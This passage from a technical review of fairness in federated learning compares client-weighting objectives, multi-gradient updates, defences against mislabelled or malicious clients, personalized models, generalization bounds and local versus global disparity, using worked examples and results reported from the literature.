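
| Objective | Loss 0.2 | Loss 0.4 | Loss 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| q-FFL, $q=1$ | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| TERM, $t=2$ | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Superquantile, $\theta=2/3$ | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| PropFair, $M=1$ | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| AFL | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The intermediate rules look much alike, except that the superquantile gives some clients zero weight, and suitable settings can make them more alike. Zhang and colleagues show that q-FFL, TERM and PropFair all amount to FedAvg with adjusted client weights. For TERM, the adjusted weights maximize the weighted loss, as in AFL, but with a penalty for moving away from the clients' shares of the data. How well each rule trains may matter more in practice than its exact formula.

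### Updates that aim to help every client

All these objectives combine the clients' losses into one number, so they permit an update that hurts one client if it helps others enough. FedMGDA+, which *Federated Learning Meets Multi-objective Optimization* (2020) introduced, treats each client's loss as a separate objective. It looks for a direction $d$ such that a small step $w \leftarrow w - \eta d$ lowers the loss of every participating client. To first order, client $k$'s loss falls by $\eta\, d \cdot \nabla F_k$. As *Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) explains, the underlying method, the multi-gradient descent algorithm, chooses the direction that makes the smallest of these improvements as large as possible:

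$$\max_d \; \min_k \; d \cdot \nabla F_k(w),$$

with a limit on the length of $d$. The answer points along the shortest vector that one can make by averaging the clients' gradients with non-negative weights.

Suppose a model has two parameters and two clients have gradients $(4, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Their average is $(1.5, 0.5)$. Its dot product with the second gradient is $-1$, so a small descent step using the average raises the second client's loss. The shortest weighted average puts 3/13 of the weight on the first client and gives about $(0.15, 0.77)$. Its dot product with each gradient is about 0.62, so both losses fall at the same rate. The weights depend on the gradients, not on the size of each loss. *AdaFed* (2024) adjusts the common direction so that clients with larger losses improve faster.

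Training stops when no direction helps every client, a condition called Pareto stationarity. This can happen at a very unequal point. With losses $w^2$ and $(w-1)^2$, any move between 0 and 1 helps one client and hurts the other, so a model that starts at 0.1 stays there. A model that starts at 2 moves down to 1 and stops, where the small client has a loss of 0 and the large one a loss of 1. The method only protects a client from becoming worse off than it already is, and only in rounds the client takes part in. It also needs each client's gradient separately, which would conflict with secure aggregation as phone keyboards use it.

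### Comparisons with plain averaging

Zhang and colleagues tuned FedAvg, AFL, q-FFL, TERM and PropFair and compared them on three image datasets and the Shakespeare text, with 10 or 20 clients that all took part in every round. PropFair was best or close to best for the worst-off tenth of clients, though not always on average. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, clients' accuracies were lower than under PropFair by a relative average of 1.3% for AFL, 1.8% for TERM, 2.2% for FedAvg and 13% for q-FFL. AFL did not always give the best worst-case accuracy on test data, which is consistent with the concern about clients with few examples. With ten clients, the worst-off tenth is a single client, so these rankings could change if the data were split differently.

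A larger test came in October 2026, when Irshaid, Varam and AlHajri (2026), in *FedPCD*, compared ten earlier methods with their own. They used 100 clients, of which 5 or 10 took part in each round, and three image datasets divided among clients with three degrees of difference, which makes 18 settings. These are the results for CIFAR-10 with five clients per round:

| Method | Average, very different clients | Worst tenth | Average, mildly different clients | Worst tenth |
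|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 48.1% | 18.7% | 71.9% | 61.7% |
| AFL | 26.8% | 7.2% | 64.1% | 54.4% |
| q-FFL | 50.6% | 24.0% | 71.2% | 61.0% |
| FedMGDA+ | 39.4% | 16.1% | 55.7% | 44.4% |
| FedLF | 65.6% | 38.6% | 73.7% | 64.2% |
| FedPCD (best of six settings) | 71.9% | 52.9% | 77.0% | 68.6% |

On CIFAR-10, AFL and FedMGDA+ did worse than plain averaging (FedAvg), even for the clients they are meant to protect. AFL may have failed there because it sampled only five clients per round, which gave it little information about who was worst off. On Fashion-MNIST, with very different clients and ten per round, AFL raised accuracy for the worst-off tenth of clients from 30.5% to 44.7%. FedMGDA+ beat FedAvg on CIFAR-100 when clients differed only mildly.

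q-FFL stayed close to FedAvg everywhere. Its five-point gain for the worst tenth in the table was its largest, and in most of the 18 settings, including all six on CIFAR-100, its worst tenth did slightly worse than FedAvg's. That is a long way from the 27 points on Vehicle. Li and colleagues' own tests also show the gain disappearing when clients' data are alike: on synthetic data drawn from the same distribution for all 100 clients, worst-tenth accuracy was 70.9% with $q=0$ and 70.3% with $q=1$. With data that differed strongly, $q=1$ raised it from 25.5% to 31.9%.

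Irshaid and colleagues also show that a low spread across clients can make a poor model look better than it is. AFL had the lowest standard deviation across clients in all six CIFAR-100 settings, but its average accuracy was only 5.6% to 14.6%, while the best methods reached 18.3% to 36.5%.

The newer methods that did well change the direction of the update. FedLF, as Mukhtiar and colleagues describe it, resolves conflicts between clients' gradients separately in each layer of the network. FedPCD starts from FedAvg's update and changes it only as much as needed to meet a minimum amount of progress, $\tau$, for each client. It also accounts for clients from the last ten rounds, so those that miss a round still constrain the update.

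FedPCD had the highest average accuracy in all 18 settings and the highest accuracy for the worst-off tenth of clients in 17. These figures use the best of six values of $\tau$, which favours FedPCD somewhat, but its lead on CIFAR-10 with very different clients and five per round is too large for that to explain. The lead narrows when clients are more alike or more of them take part. Its lead over FedLF in average accuracy fell from 6.3 points with five clients per round to 0.2 with ten. Accuracy for the worst-off tenth stayed below 8% under every method on CIFAR-100 with very different clients. The convergence proof assumes that some direction always gives every client enough progress, which is false for the two clients at 0 and 1.

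## When the model overfits some clients

Ordinary averaging can overfit the model to the clients that supply most of the data. AFL and q-FFL correct this by giving more weight to clients with high losses, but a client can have a high loss for other reasons. It may have so few examples that its measured loss is mostly chance, its labels may be wrong, or its owner may want to sabotage the training. Giving such a client more weight fits the model to noise and makes it perform worse for the other clients.

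### What a small sample can guarantee

AFL compares clients by their losses on training data, although what matters to a client is the loss on data the model has not seen. Mohri and colleagues proved a bound on the difference. Let client $k$ hold $n_k$ of the $n$ training examples, so that its share is $p_k = n_k/n$, and let the loss lie between 0 and $M$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds for every model $w$ and every mixture $\lambda$ in the set $\Lambda$:

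$$L_\lambda(w) \;\le\; \hat L_\lambda(w) + 2\,\mathfrak{R}(\lambda) + M\epsilon + M\sqrt{\frac{s(\lambda)}{2n}\log\frac{|\Lambda_\epsilon|}{\delta}} .$$

- $L_\lambda(w)$ is the loss on new data from the mixture, and $\hat L_\lambda(w) = \sum_k \lambda_k F_k(w)$ is the loss on the training data with the same weights.
- $\mathfrak{R}(\lambda)$, the weighted Rademacher complexity, measures how well models of the chosen kind can fit random noise.
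- $\Lambda_\epsilon$ is a finite list that contains a close match, to within $\epsilon$, for every mixture in $\Lambda$.
- $s(\lambda)$ is the skewness, which measures how far the mixture departs from the clients' shares of the data.

The skewness is one plus the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of proportions:

$$s(\lambda) = 1 + \sum_k \frac{(\lambda_k - p_k)^2}{p_k} = \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k^2}{p_k}.$$

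It equals 1 when the mixture matches the training data and grows as weight moves to clients with few examples. Since the last term of the bound depends on $s/n$, a mixture with skewness $s$ gets roughly the guarantee of an ordinary sample of $n/s$ examples. In the Adult census data, 413 of the 32,561 people have a doctorate, which gives these figures:

| Weight on doctorate holders | Skewness | Equivalent number of examples |
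|---|---|---|
| 1.3% (their share of the data) | 1 | 32,561 |
| 10% | 1.6 | about 20,200 |
| 50% | 20 | about 1,630 |
| 100% | 79 | 413 |

If $\Lambda$ contains every mixture, AFL's guarantee must cover the one in the last row. Although AFL trains on 32,561 people, its worst-case guarantee is then only as strong as one from a sample of 413. With $M=1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, and ignoring the size of $\Lambda_\epsilon$, the last term of the bound rises from 0.007 to 0.060. The complexity term can grow in the same way, so putting extra weight on a tiny client is riskier when the model is flexible.

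In one place, Mohri and colleagues give the largest possible skewness as the maximum of $1/n_k$. It should be the maximum of $n/n_k$, because putting all the weight on client $k$ gives $s = 1/p_k = n/n_k$. The printed formula would give about 0.002 on Adult, but skewness cannot be less than 1.

### Keeping weight off very small samples

AFL penalizes skewed weights because of this bound, and the penalty is the chi-squared divergence multiplied by a constant. A developer can also limit the skewness by allowing only mixtures with $s(\lambda) \le r$. On Adult, $r=2$ lets the weight on doctorate holders rise to about 12.5%, ten times their share of the data, and keeps the equivalent sample size at 16,280 or more. With $r=10$, the weight can rise to about 35%, and the equivalent sample size is at least 3,256.

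Such a limit loosens Mohri and colleagues' bound if the model's real users fall outside it, by adding $M$ times the distance between the real population and the nearest allowed mixture. If everyone who used the Adult model had a doctorate and the limit were $r=2$, this term could reach $1.75M$, which exceeds the maximum possible loss. A developer who has some idea of which populations are likely can instead add the logarithm of each mixture's probability to the objective, which steers the adversary toward plausible mixtures.

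For phones, the more practical remedy is to group clients into larger domains. Suppose 1,000 phones hold 100 examples each. In a second version of the bound, which treats each client separately, the chance term for a client is

$$M\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n_k}\log\frac{K}{\delta}},$$

where $K$ is the number of clients. With $M=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this comes to 0.22 for every phone. Ten domains of 100 phones would have 10,000 examples each, and the term would fall to 0.016.

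Mohri and colleagues advise making each domain large and fairly uniform, either by clustering clients with similar data or by using what the developer knows, such as the phone owner's native language or the app in use. Uniformity matters because AFL with these domains protects each domain's average, not each phone. Ro and colleagues show that the worst-off client's expected loss is no higher than the worst-off domain's if every client's data is a mixture of the domains' data. In their Spanish keyboard test, where the domains were countries or regions, this guarantee would not cover a user who writes quite unlike other people in the same country.

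### Fairer in training, less fair in testing

Giving every client equal weight is a simpler way to help small clients, but it also increases skewness. For two clients with 900 and 100 examples, equal weights have a skewness of 2.8, so the 1,000 examples have an effective sample size of about 360.

Li and colleagues compared this approach with q-FFL on their four datasets. They describe equal weighting as tending to look fairer than q-FFL on the training data and less fair on the test data. The variance of accuracy across clients, where lower means more equal, was:

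| Dataset | Training, equal weights | Training, q-FFL | Testing, equal weights | Testing, q-FFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 366 | 292 | 525 | 472 |
| Vehicle | 261 | 37 | 267 | 48 |
| Tweets | 188 | 143 | 560 | 509 |
| Shakespeare | 32 | 56 | 71 | 54 |

By this measure, the order of the two methods reverses between training and testing only on Shakespeare. The order also reverses there for accuracy on the worst tenth of clients, where equal weighting led q-FFL by 54.1% to 48.0% in training but trailed it by 41.0% to 42.1% in testing. Worst-tenth accuracy has a smaller reversal on the synthetic data. On Vehicle and the tweets, q-FFL was more equal than equal weighting in both training and testing.

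Li and colleagues suggest that equal weighting overfits clients with few examples because the weights never change, whereas q-FFL lowers a client's weight once its loss is small. The first half of this explanation fits the data, since the Shakespeare roles vary widely in size (mean 3,749 examples, standard deviation 6,912), while the Vehicle sensors all have similar numbers of examples.

The second half cannot explain the Shakespeare result, because $q$ was only 0.001 there and the weights barely changed. q-FFL probably avoided overfitting because it still sampled clients in proportion to their data. The test variances for Shakespeare also changed a lot between random splits (by 38 and 27), so the reversal in testing may be partly due to chance. The 13-point drop between training and testing for the worst tenth under equal weights is harder to attribute to chance. A developer should therefore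 judge fairness on held-out data, although small clients have the least data to hold out.

### When a high loss means bad data

More data does not help when a client's labels are wrong. Suppose ten clients have the same amount of data. Nine are honest and have a loss of 0.2 each, while the tenth has random labels and a loss of 2. The tenth client gets 10% of the weight under FedAvg, 53% under q-FFL with $q=1$, 92% with $q=2$ and all of it under AFL. Training cannot bring its loss down, as with the coin-flip labels in the earlier AFL example, so its weight stays high.

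In *Ditto*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2020) measured the effect on pictures of clothes. They gave some clients random labels and recorded average accuracy on the honest clients only. With no corrupted clients, FedAvg scored 91.1% and TERM, which weights clients by an exponential of their loss, scored 90.9%. With random labels at 20% of clients, FedAvg fell to 89.7% and TERM to 75.1%. At 50%, FedAvg scored 85.5% and TERM 63.7%. TERM also did worse at higher fairness settings, which fits the explanation that it was overfitting the corrupted clients.

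Defences against bad clients tend to make the opposite mistake, because many of them discard or shrink updates that look unusual. If five clients send updates of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 2.0 for some parameter, the average is 0.52 and the median is 0.2. Using the median protects the model if the fifth client is an attacker, but if that client is the only hospital that treats a rare disease, it discards the one update that would have helped the hospital's patients.

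*Ditto* tests six such defences, including the median and clipping, which shrinks large updates. Some were more accurate than plain averaging, but their accuracy was less even across the honest clients. Others did not improve accuracy. When 10% of clients sent malicious updates scaled up to dominate the average, clipping raised accuracy on handwritten characters from 51.7% to 79.5%. When 20% of clients did so, accuracy with clipping was 6.1%.

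A client that the server wrongly flags as an attacker may suffer harms beyond a worse model. Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 121 papers on fairness and bias in federated learning in *Fairness in Federated Learning: Fairness for Whom?* and point out that such a client can lose its reputation, its place in later training tasks and any payment for taking part. They recommend that developers weigh the harm of excluding an honest client against the risk of missing an attacker. The balance probably differs between a keyboard app trained on millions of phones, which can lose one of them, and a group of ten hospitals.

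The conflict arises because fair methods and filters often use the same measure, such as a client's loss. *FedPCA* (Wu, Yan et al., 2025) shows on a set of brain scans that clients with rare data and clients with wrong labels both have higher losses than the rest. A fair method raised the weight of both kinds of client, and adding a defence against wrong labels lowered the weight of both. When some of the data was mislabelled, existing fair methods could do worse than FedAvg.

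Wu and colleagues' remedy adds a second measurement that does not use the labels. The dispersion score measures how clearly the model separates a client's examples into clusters:

$$S_k = \log \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{C} n_{k,j}\, \lVert \bar\mu_k - \mu_{k,j} \rVert^2}{C-1},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $n_{k,j}$ is the number of client $k$'s examples in cluster $j$, $\mu_{k,j}$ is the centre of that cluster and $\bar\mu_k$ is the centre of all the client's examples. A client with rare data usually has a high loss and a low score, because the model cannot tell its examples apart. If the score is high and the loss is high as well, the model separates the examples clearly but disagrees with the labels, so the labels are probably wrong.

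In each round of FedPCA:

1. Every client sends the server its loss and its dispersion score.
2. The server sorts the clients into three clusters, for common data, rare data and suspect labels.
3. Clients with suspect labels either skip training or train only on examples for which the model is confident, using its predictions as the labels.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with low scores and reliable labels.

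FedPCA always fits three clusters, so it might flag honest clients in a federation where every label is correct. A client whose data are both rare and mislabelled would have a high loss and a low score, and could be mistaken for one whose data are only rare. With only a handful of hospitals, the server would also have very few points to sort into three clusters.

*FedTilt* instead uses TERM's negative tilt. In a toy test with two clients, one class of each client's data contained outliers. With a tilt of −100, the outliers did not distort the boundary between the classes, and the two clients had similar accuracy. But a negative tilt gives less weight to every example with a high loss, including rare but valid ones, and two artificial clients are too few to show how often that would matter.

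Unreliable clients can also widen the gap between protected groups, even without a deliberate attack on group fairness. The experiments in *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (2026) cover training in which each client communicates with the server only once. On records of law students, the demographic parity gap was as follows:

| Unreliable clients | New defence | FedASL | FedNolowe |
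|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.26 |

The problem would not have shown up in the accuracy figures. With 40% unreliable clients, FedNolowe was more accurate than the new defence (87.9% against 85.1%), although its gap was four times as large.

### A separate model for each client

A single shared model has to compromise between clients, and so one bad client can harm all the others. *Ditto* keeps the shared model but also gives every client a model of its own. Client $k$ looks for the model $v_k$ that minimises

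$$F_k(v_k) + \frac{c}{2}\,\lVert v_k - w^* \rVert^2,$$

where $w^*$ is the best shared model and $c$ sets how strongly the client's own model must stay close to it. (Li and colleagues write $\lambda$ for $c$.) With $c=0$ each client trains alone, and with a very large $c$ everyone uses the shared model.

In the example of clients with 900 and 100 examples and losses $w^2$ and $(w-1)^2$, FedAvg's shared model is 0.1. With $c=2$, the small client's own model is 0.55 and its loss falls from 0.81 to 0.20. The large client's model moves to 0.05 and its loss falls from 0.01 to 0.0025, so neither client gains at the other's expense. A smaller $c$ would lower both training losses further, but a client with few examples would start to overfit its data.

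Training uses FedAvg for the shared model $w$, but each chosen client also takes several steps on its own model, $v_k \leftarrow v_k - \eta\,[\nabla F_k(v_k) + c\,(v_k - w)]$, and keeps that model local.

The personal models never affect the shared one, so clients send no more data than in FedAvg, and secure aggregation still works.

Li and colleagues work out the best $c$ for a simple problem in which each client estimates one number from $n$ noisy measurements. Without attackers it is

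$$c^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\tau^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the clients' true values. If $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\tau^2 = 0.5$, a client with 10 measurements should use 0.2 and one with 100 should use 0.02. Clients should rely less on the shared model when they have more data of their own, differ more from one another, or face more or stronger attackers. In this problem, the same value gives the lowest average error and the most equal errors. A real federation would not know $\tau^2$ or the number of attackers.

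In the experiments, the average accuracy on honest clients was:

| Data and bad clients | FedAvg | TERM | Each client alone | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, none | 91.1% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 94.3% |
| Clothing, 80% with random labels | 75.3% | 54.7% | 87.9% | 90.7% |
| Clothing, 50% with scaled-up malicious updates | 27.5% | 13.1% | 87.6% | 87.3% |
| Handwriting, none | 80.4% | 80.9% | 62.8% | 83.4% |
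| Handwriting, 50% with random labels | 72.7% | 56.2% | 62.7% | 76.2% |
| Handwriting, 20% with scaled-up malicious updates | 31.4% | 29.9% | 62.0% | 61.3% |

Ditto was the most accurate method when the shared model was still useful. When attackers had ruined the shared model, Ditto did about as well as clients training alone, which is roughly the best one could hope for. Its accuracy also varied a little less across clients, with a standard deviation of 6 points on clean clothing data, against 8 for FedAvg and 7 for TERM.

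Other personalised methods share Ditto's advantage. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, with no attackers, Ditto scored 91.4%, and training the finished shared model a little further on each client's data scored 91.2%. When half the clients had random labels, both scored 72.1%, and another personalised method scored 75.6%. Mohri and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that a client could blend AFL's model with one of its own.

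Personalisation also has practical drawbacks. Each client must store its own model between rounds, which is of little use to a phone that trains only once. Such a phone can adapt the finished shared model instead, but this worked less well when 20% of clients sent scaled-up malicious updates. In Li and colleagues' tests, clients chose $c$ on their own held-out data and were assumed to know whether an attack was strong, which an ordinary phone or hospital would have no obvious way to tell.

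### Clients that never took part

Most phones that use a model never help train it. Wang, Long and Mao (2025), in *Generalization in Federated Learning*, divide the difference between a model's training loss and its loss on new clients into two parts. The out-of-sample gap is the increase in loss on new data from the clients that trained the model. The participation gap is the further increase on clients that did not. If the loss is 0.30 on the training data, 0.36 on new data from the same clients and 0.45 on new clients, the out-of-sample gap is 0.06 and the participation gap is 0.09.

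To bound the participation gap, Wang and colleagues imagine that clients come in pairs and a coin toss decides which one of each pair trains. The gap is then limited by how much the finished model $W$ reveals about each toss $V_i$. For losses between 0 and 1 and $K$ participating clients,

$$|\text{participation gap}| \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\sqrt{2\, I(W; V_i)},$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, given the data of the clients in the pair. If nobody could tell from the model which clients had trained, then having trained would bring no advantage on average.

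Differential privacy, which adds noise so that little can be learned from the model about any one participant, therefore also limits the participation gap. With a privacy budget of $\varepsilon = 1$ for the whole training process, the bound is $\sqrt{2/K}$, or about 0.32 for 20 hospitals and 0.045 for 1,000 phones. A small gap does not mean the model is good, since a model that ignored its training data would have no gap. The noise can also lower accuracy for everyone.

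Wang and colleagues also tested FedAvg on two datasets, where a version of their bounds based on the model's losses followed the measured gaps. *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning* (2026) also gives separate bounds for the two gaps. Its framework allows several levels of sampling, such as regions, then hospitals, then patients. These bounds depend on how far the distribution of trained models shifts when one learns which candidates were sampled.

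Wang and colleagues' theory assumes that the clients that train are a random draw from the population that will use the model. Phones probably do not meet this assumption, because the ones that qualify for training differ from the rest. The theory covers the gap that comes from sampling too few clients, which shrinks as the sample grows, but not the gap between people whose phones qualify and people whose phones never do. The gap it covers is also an average over new clients, so a few of them could do far worse.

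AFL offers some protection to clients that took no part in training if their data resemble a mixture of the training data. A phone that never trained but belongs to a well-represented domain gets the same guarantee as the phones that did. If a client's data are unlike any such mixture, the bound includes their distance from the nearest one and may be too loose to guarantee anything. Ditto helps such a client only if the client has labelled data to adapt the shared model.

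A developer can measure part of the participation gap by keeping some clients out of training and testing the finished model on them. Phones that cannot run the training task may still be able to run this test, which takes much less computation, but they would need to be online and hold examples with known answers.

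## Measuring discrimination within clients and across the federation

In a federation, the fairness gap between protected groups can be measured locally or globally. The local gap compares, for example, the men and women at one client. The global gap compares all the men with all the women, whichever client holds their data. Either gap can be zero while the other is large.

### How the two gaps come apart

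Suppose two banks, client 1 and client 2, share one model and have 100 loan applicants each. Most applicants at client 1 are men and most at client 2 are women. The model approves 60% of everyone at client 1 and 30% of everyone at client 2.

| | Men with loans | Women with loans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 0 |
| Client 2 | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 0 |
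| Both together | 54 of 100 (54%) | 36 of 100 (36%) | 18 points |

Both banks treat men and women the same, yet a man is one and a half times as likely as a woman to get a loan, because most women apply to the bank with the lower approval rate.

Suppose that each bank has 50 men and 50 women. Client 1 approves 25 men and 15 women, and client 2 approves 15 men and 25 women. Each bank has a 20-point gap, but overall 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women get loans, so the global gap is zero. One shared model can produce this result if it relies on a feature whose correlation with sex differs between the two regions. For example, it might favour people in a trade that employs mostly men in one region and mostly women in the other.

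A short calculation covers both cases. Let $m_k$ be the share of all men who belong to client $k$, $w_k$ the share of all women who do, and $r_k^m$ and $r_k^w$ the approval rates for men and women there. The overall rate for men minus the overall rate for women is

$$\sum_k m_k r_k^m - \sum_k w_k r_k^w = \sum_k w_k\,(r_k^m - r_k^w) + \sum_k (m_k - w_k)\, r_k^m .$$

The first sum on the right averages the local differences, and the second depends on how men and women are distributed across clients. In the first case the local differences are zero and the second sum is $0.6 \times 0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$. In the second case men and women are distributed across the two clients in the same way, so the second sum is zero, and the local differences of 0.2 and −0.2 cancel in the first sum. The same formula works for equalized odds if we count only people with the same true outcome.

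### Unique, redundant and masked disparity

Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, use mutual information to describe the mismatch. Let $A$ be a person's sex, $\hat Y$ the model's prediction and $C$ the client. The global disparity is $I(A;\hat Y)$, the amount that the prediction reveals about the person's sex. The local disparity is $I(A;\hat Y \mid C)$, the amount it reveals to someone who already knows the client, averaged over clients in proportion to their data. Each is zero exactly when the corresponding demographic parity gaps are zero.

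Hamman and Dutta also prove that mutual information limits the size of the gap. If a fraction $\alpha$ of people are women,

$$\text{global gap} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\alpha(1-\alpha)}\sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(A;\hat Y)},$$

with the information in natural-log units (one bit is 0.693 of these). In the first lending case the global disparity is 0.024 bits. The limit is then 0.181, just above the actual gap of 0.18.

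The two disparities share one component, and each has another of its own:

$$I(A;\hat Y) = \text{unique} + \text{redundant}, \qquad I(A;\hat Y \mid C) = \text{unique} + \text{masked}.$$

- Unique disparity is information about sex that the prediction provides and the client's identity does not. If men and women are equally common at both clients and the model approves every man and no woman, both disparities are one bit, all of it unique.
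- Redundant disparity is information that the prediction and the client's identity both provide. If one client is 90% women, the other is 90% men, and the model approves only the second client's applicants, the local disparity is zero and the global disparity is 0.53 bits.
- Masked disparity appears only when one looks at the prediction and the client together. If the model approves only men at one client and only women at the other, the global disparity is zero and the local disparity is one bit.

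The lending cases are milder versions of the last two. The first lending case has 0.024 bits of redundant disparity, and the second has 0.030 bits of masked disparity.

The theorems follow from the fact that none of the three components can be negative. Eliminating local disparity at every client removes the unique and masked components but leaves any redundant component. Eliminating global disparity leaves any masked component. Both disparities are zero only when all three components are zero. Local disparity is guaranteed not to exceed global disparity only if the masked component is zero.

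Hamman and Dutta also give conditions under which local fairness is enough. Redundant disparity cannot exceed $I(A;C)$, the amount that the client's identity reveals about sex. If every client has the same proportion of women, $I(A;C)$ is zero, and closing the local gaps closes the global gap. Developers can rarely arrange that, since they do not choose who goes to which hospital. Redundant disparity is also zero if all clients receive favourable predictions at the same rate and there is no masked disparity.

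The names of the components can mislead, although the theorems still hold. In particular, masked disparity does not always mean that clients have opposite biases. Suppose one client has 90 men and 10 women, the other has the reverse, and the model approves 60% of men and 40% of women at both. The gap is 20 points in men's favour at each client and overall, yet there is no unique disparity, 0.029 bits of redundant disparity and 0.011 bits of masked disparity. Unique disparity is zero because its definition uses only how strongly sex is associated with the prediction and with the client, and here the association with the client is stronger.

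### What happens when clients fix only their own gaps

A client can reduce its local gap without seeing anyone else's data, by adding a penalty for unequal approval rates to its training loss. Hamman and Dutta tried this with FedAvg on the Adult census records, which they divided between two clients in three ways. The disparities are in bits:

| Division of the records | Local, before | Local, after | Global, before | Global, after |
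|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.036 | 0.006 | 0.036 | 0.006 |
| Women mostly at one client | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.043 | 0.063 |
| High-earning men and low-earning women mostly at one client, everyone else at the other | 0.176 | 0.094 | 0.032 | 0.042 |

The penalty worked well when the clients were alike. When women were concentrated at one client, it increased the global disparity by almost half and also raised the local disparity, which had been tiny. In the third division, the local disparity fell by nearly half but the global one rose. Hamman and Dutta tested only one penalty strength, and the third division is deliberately extreme, so these results show that a local fix can worsen disparity but not how often it would.

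### The accuracy cost of closing the gaps

A developer can always close both gaps by approving the same share of each sex at each client. The question is how many wrong decisions this requires. In the first lending case, suppose that 60% of each sex at client 1 and 30% at client 2 would repay, and that the model predicts this perfectly. Three requirements then have very different costs:

- Closing the local gaps costs nothing, since they are already zero.
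- Closing only the global gap takes at least 18 wrong decisions out of 200, such as refusing nine men at client 1 who would repay and lending to nine women at client 2 who would default. Accuracy falls to 91%, and each bank now favours women by 11 points.
- Closing all the gaps means that both banks must approve the same share of applicants. At 45%, client 1 refuses 15 people who would repay and client 2 lends to 15 who would default, so accuracy is 85%.

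The conflict arises because the gap here is demographic parity. By equalized odds, the perfect model has no gap at either level.

Hamman and Dutta generalize this calculation. Their method uses how often each combination of sex, true outcome and client occurs in the data to compute the highest accuracy a model can reach within chosen limits on local and global disparity. On synthetic data with 90% women at one client and 90% men at the other, a model with no local or global disparity could not exceed 64% accuracy. This ceiling is optimistic because the calculation allows for models that know the true outcomes in advance.

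Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning*, measured the cost for real predictions. They trained a model with FedAvg and then adjusted its decisions to meet a limit of 0.01 on the local gaps, the global gap or both. They used three tasks:

- predicting income, with two clients (people with and without a doctorate) and demographic parity between the sexes
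- predicting public health insurance, with the 50 US states as clients and equal true positive rates for white and non-white people
- diagnosing skin lesions from photographs, with five clients divided by patients' age and equal rates of correct diagnosis for the sexes.

The local gap here is the average over clients.

| Task | Limit on | Local gap | Global gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Neither | 0.287 | 0.226 | 84.5% |
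| | Local | 0.044 | 0.023 | 81.0% |
| | Global | 0.155 | 0.003 | 81.0% |
| | Both | 0.039 | 0.003 | 81.0% |
| Insurance | Neither | 0.103 | 0.062 | 77.8% |
| | Local | 0.048 | 0.020 | 76.5% |
| | Global | 0.163 | 0.001 | 76.6% |
| | Both | 0.041 | 0.001 | 76.4% |
| Skin lesions | Neither | 0.421 | 0.198 | 75.4% |
| | Local | 0.116 | 0.161 | 69.5% |
| | Global | 0.241 | 0.048 | 74.9% |
| | Both | 0.113 | 0.056 | 69.4% |

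On income and insurance, limiting either the local or the global gap alone reduced accuracy about as much as limiting both, so a developer who has accepted one limit might as well impose the other. On skin lesions, the local limit caused nearly all the loss in accuracy. On insurance, closing only the global gap raised the average local gap from 0.103 to 0.163, so on average people of different races were treated less equally within their own state than if the developer had done nothing.

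The adjustment relies on a simplified description of what the trained model can achieve, so the true minimum loss of accuracy could be somewhat lower. It also applies a separate, partly random rule to each group at each client, which requires each person's sex or race at the time of the decision.

The loss of accuracy depends on how unevenly the groups are spread across clients. In a separate test on the skin photographs, Duan and colleagues lowered both gaps from 0.3 to 0.05. Accuracy fell by 5.5% of its initial value when every client had 40% women, and by 8.1% when the share of women ranged from 10% to 90%.

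In the experiments of *LoGoFair* (2025), limiting both the local gap within clients and the global gap across the federation generally reduced accuracy slightly more than limiting only one. The local and global gaps became more similar as clients' data became more alike. In *FedFACT*, tightening the local limit while keeping the global limit fixed lowered accuracy on the Adult dataset and on a dataset of criminal defendants.

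### What joining a federation does to a client's gap

Training with other clients instead of alone can also change a client's gap. Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, tested this with US census data from 51 clients, the 50 states and Puerto Rico. Each client had data on 1,000 people for training and 2,000 for testing. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, had public health coverage or had a job.

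Chang and Shokri trained three kinds of model: one for each client on its own data, one on all the data pooled, and one with FedAvg, in which every client took part in every round. They measured the gaps on each client's own test data and averaged them over clients and five runs. They also trained models to predict age from photographs of celebrities, which they divided among clients at random. The equalized odds gaps were:

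| Task and protected attribute | Each client alone | Pooled | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Income, race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Health coverage, sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Health coverage, race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Employment, sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Employment, race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| Age from photographs, sex | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.264 |

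Federated training made the models more accurate on every task. On income, for example, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 78.5%, almost as high as with pooled data (78.7%). The fairness gaps narrowed for health coverage and employment, widened for income by sex and for the photographs, and hardly changed for income by race.

Chang and Shokri conclude that federated training produces more bias than pooled training. This holds for income and the photographs, but on the other two tasks the federated gaps were the same as the pooled ones or slightly smaller. For income by sex, pooling alone produced 0.031 of the 0.052 increase, and the pooled gap varied by about 0.03 between runs. The photographs are better evidence that averaging clients' models can itself widen a gap.

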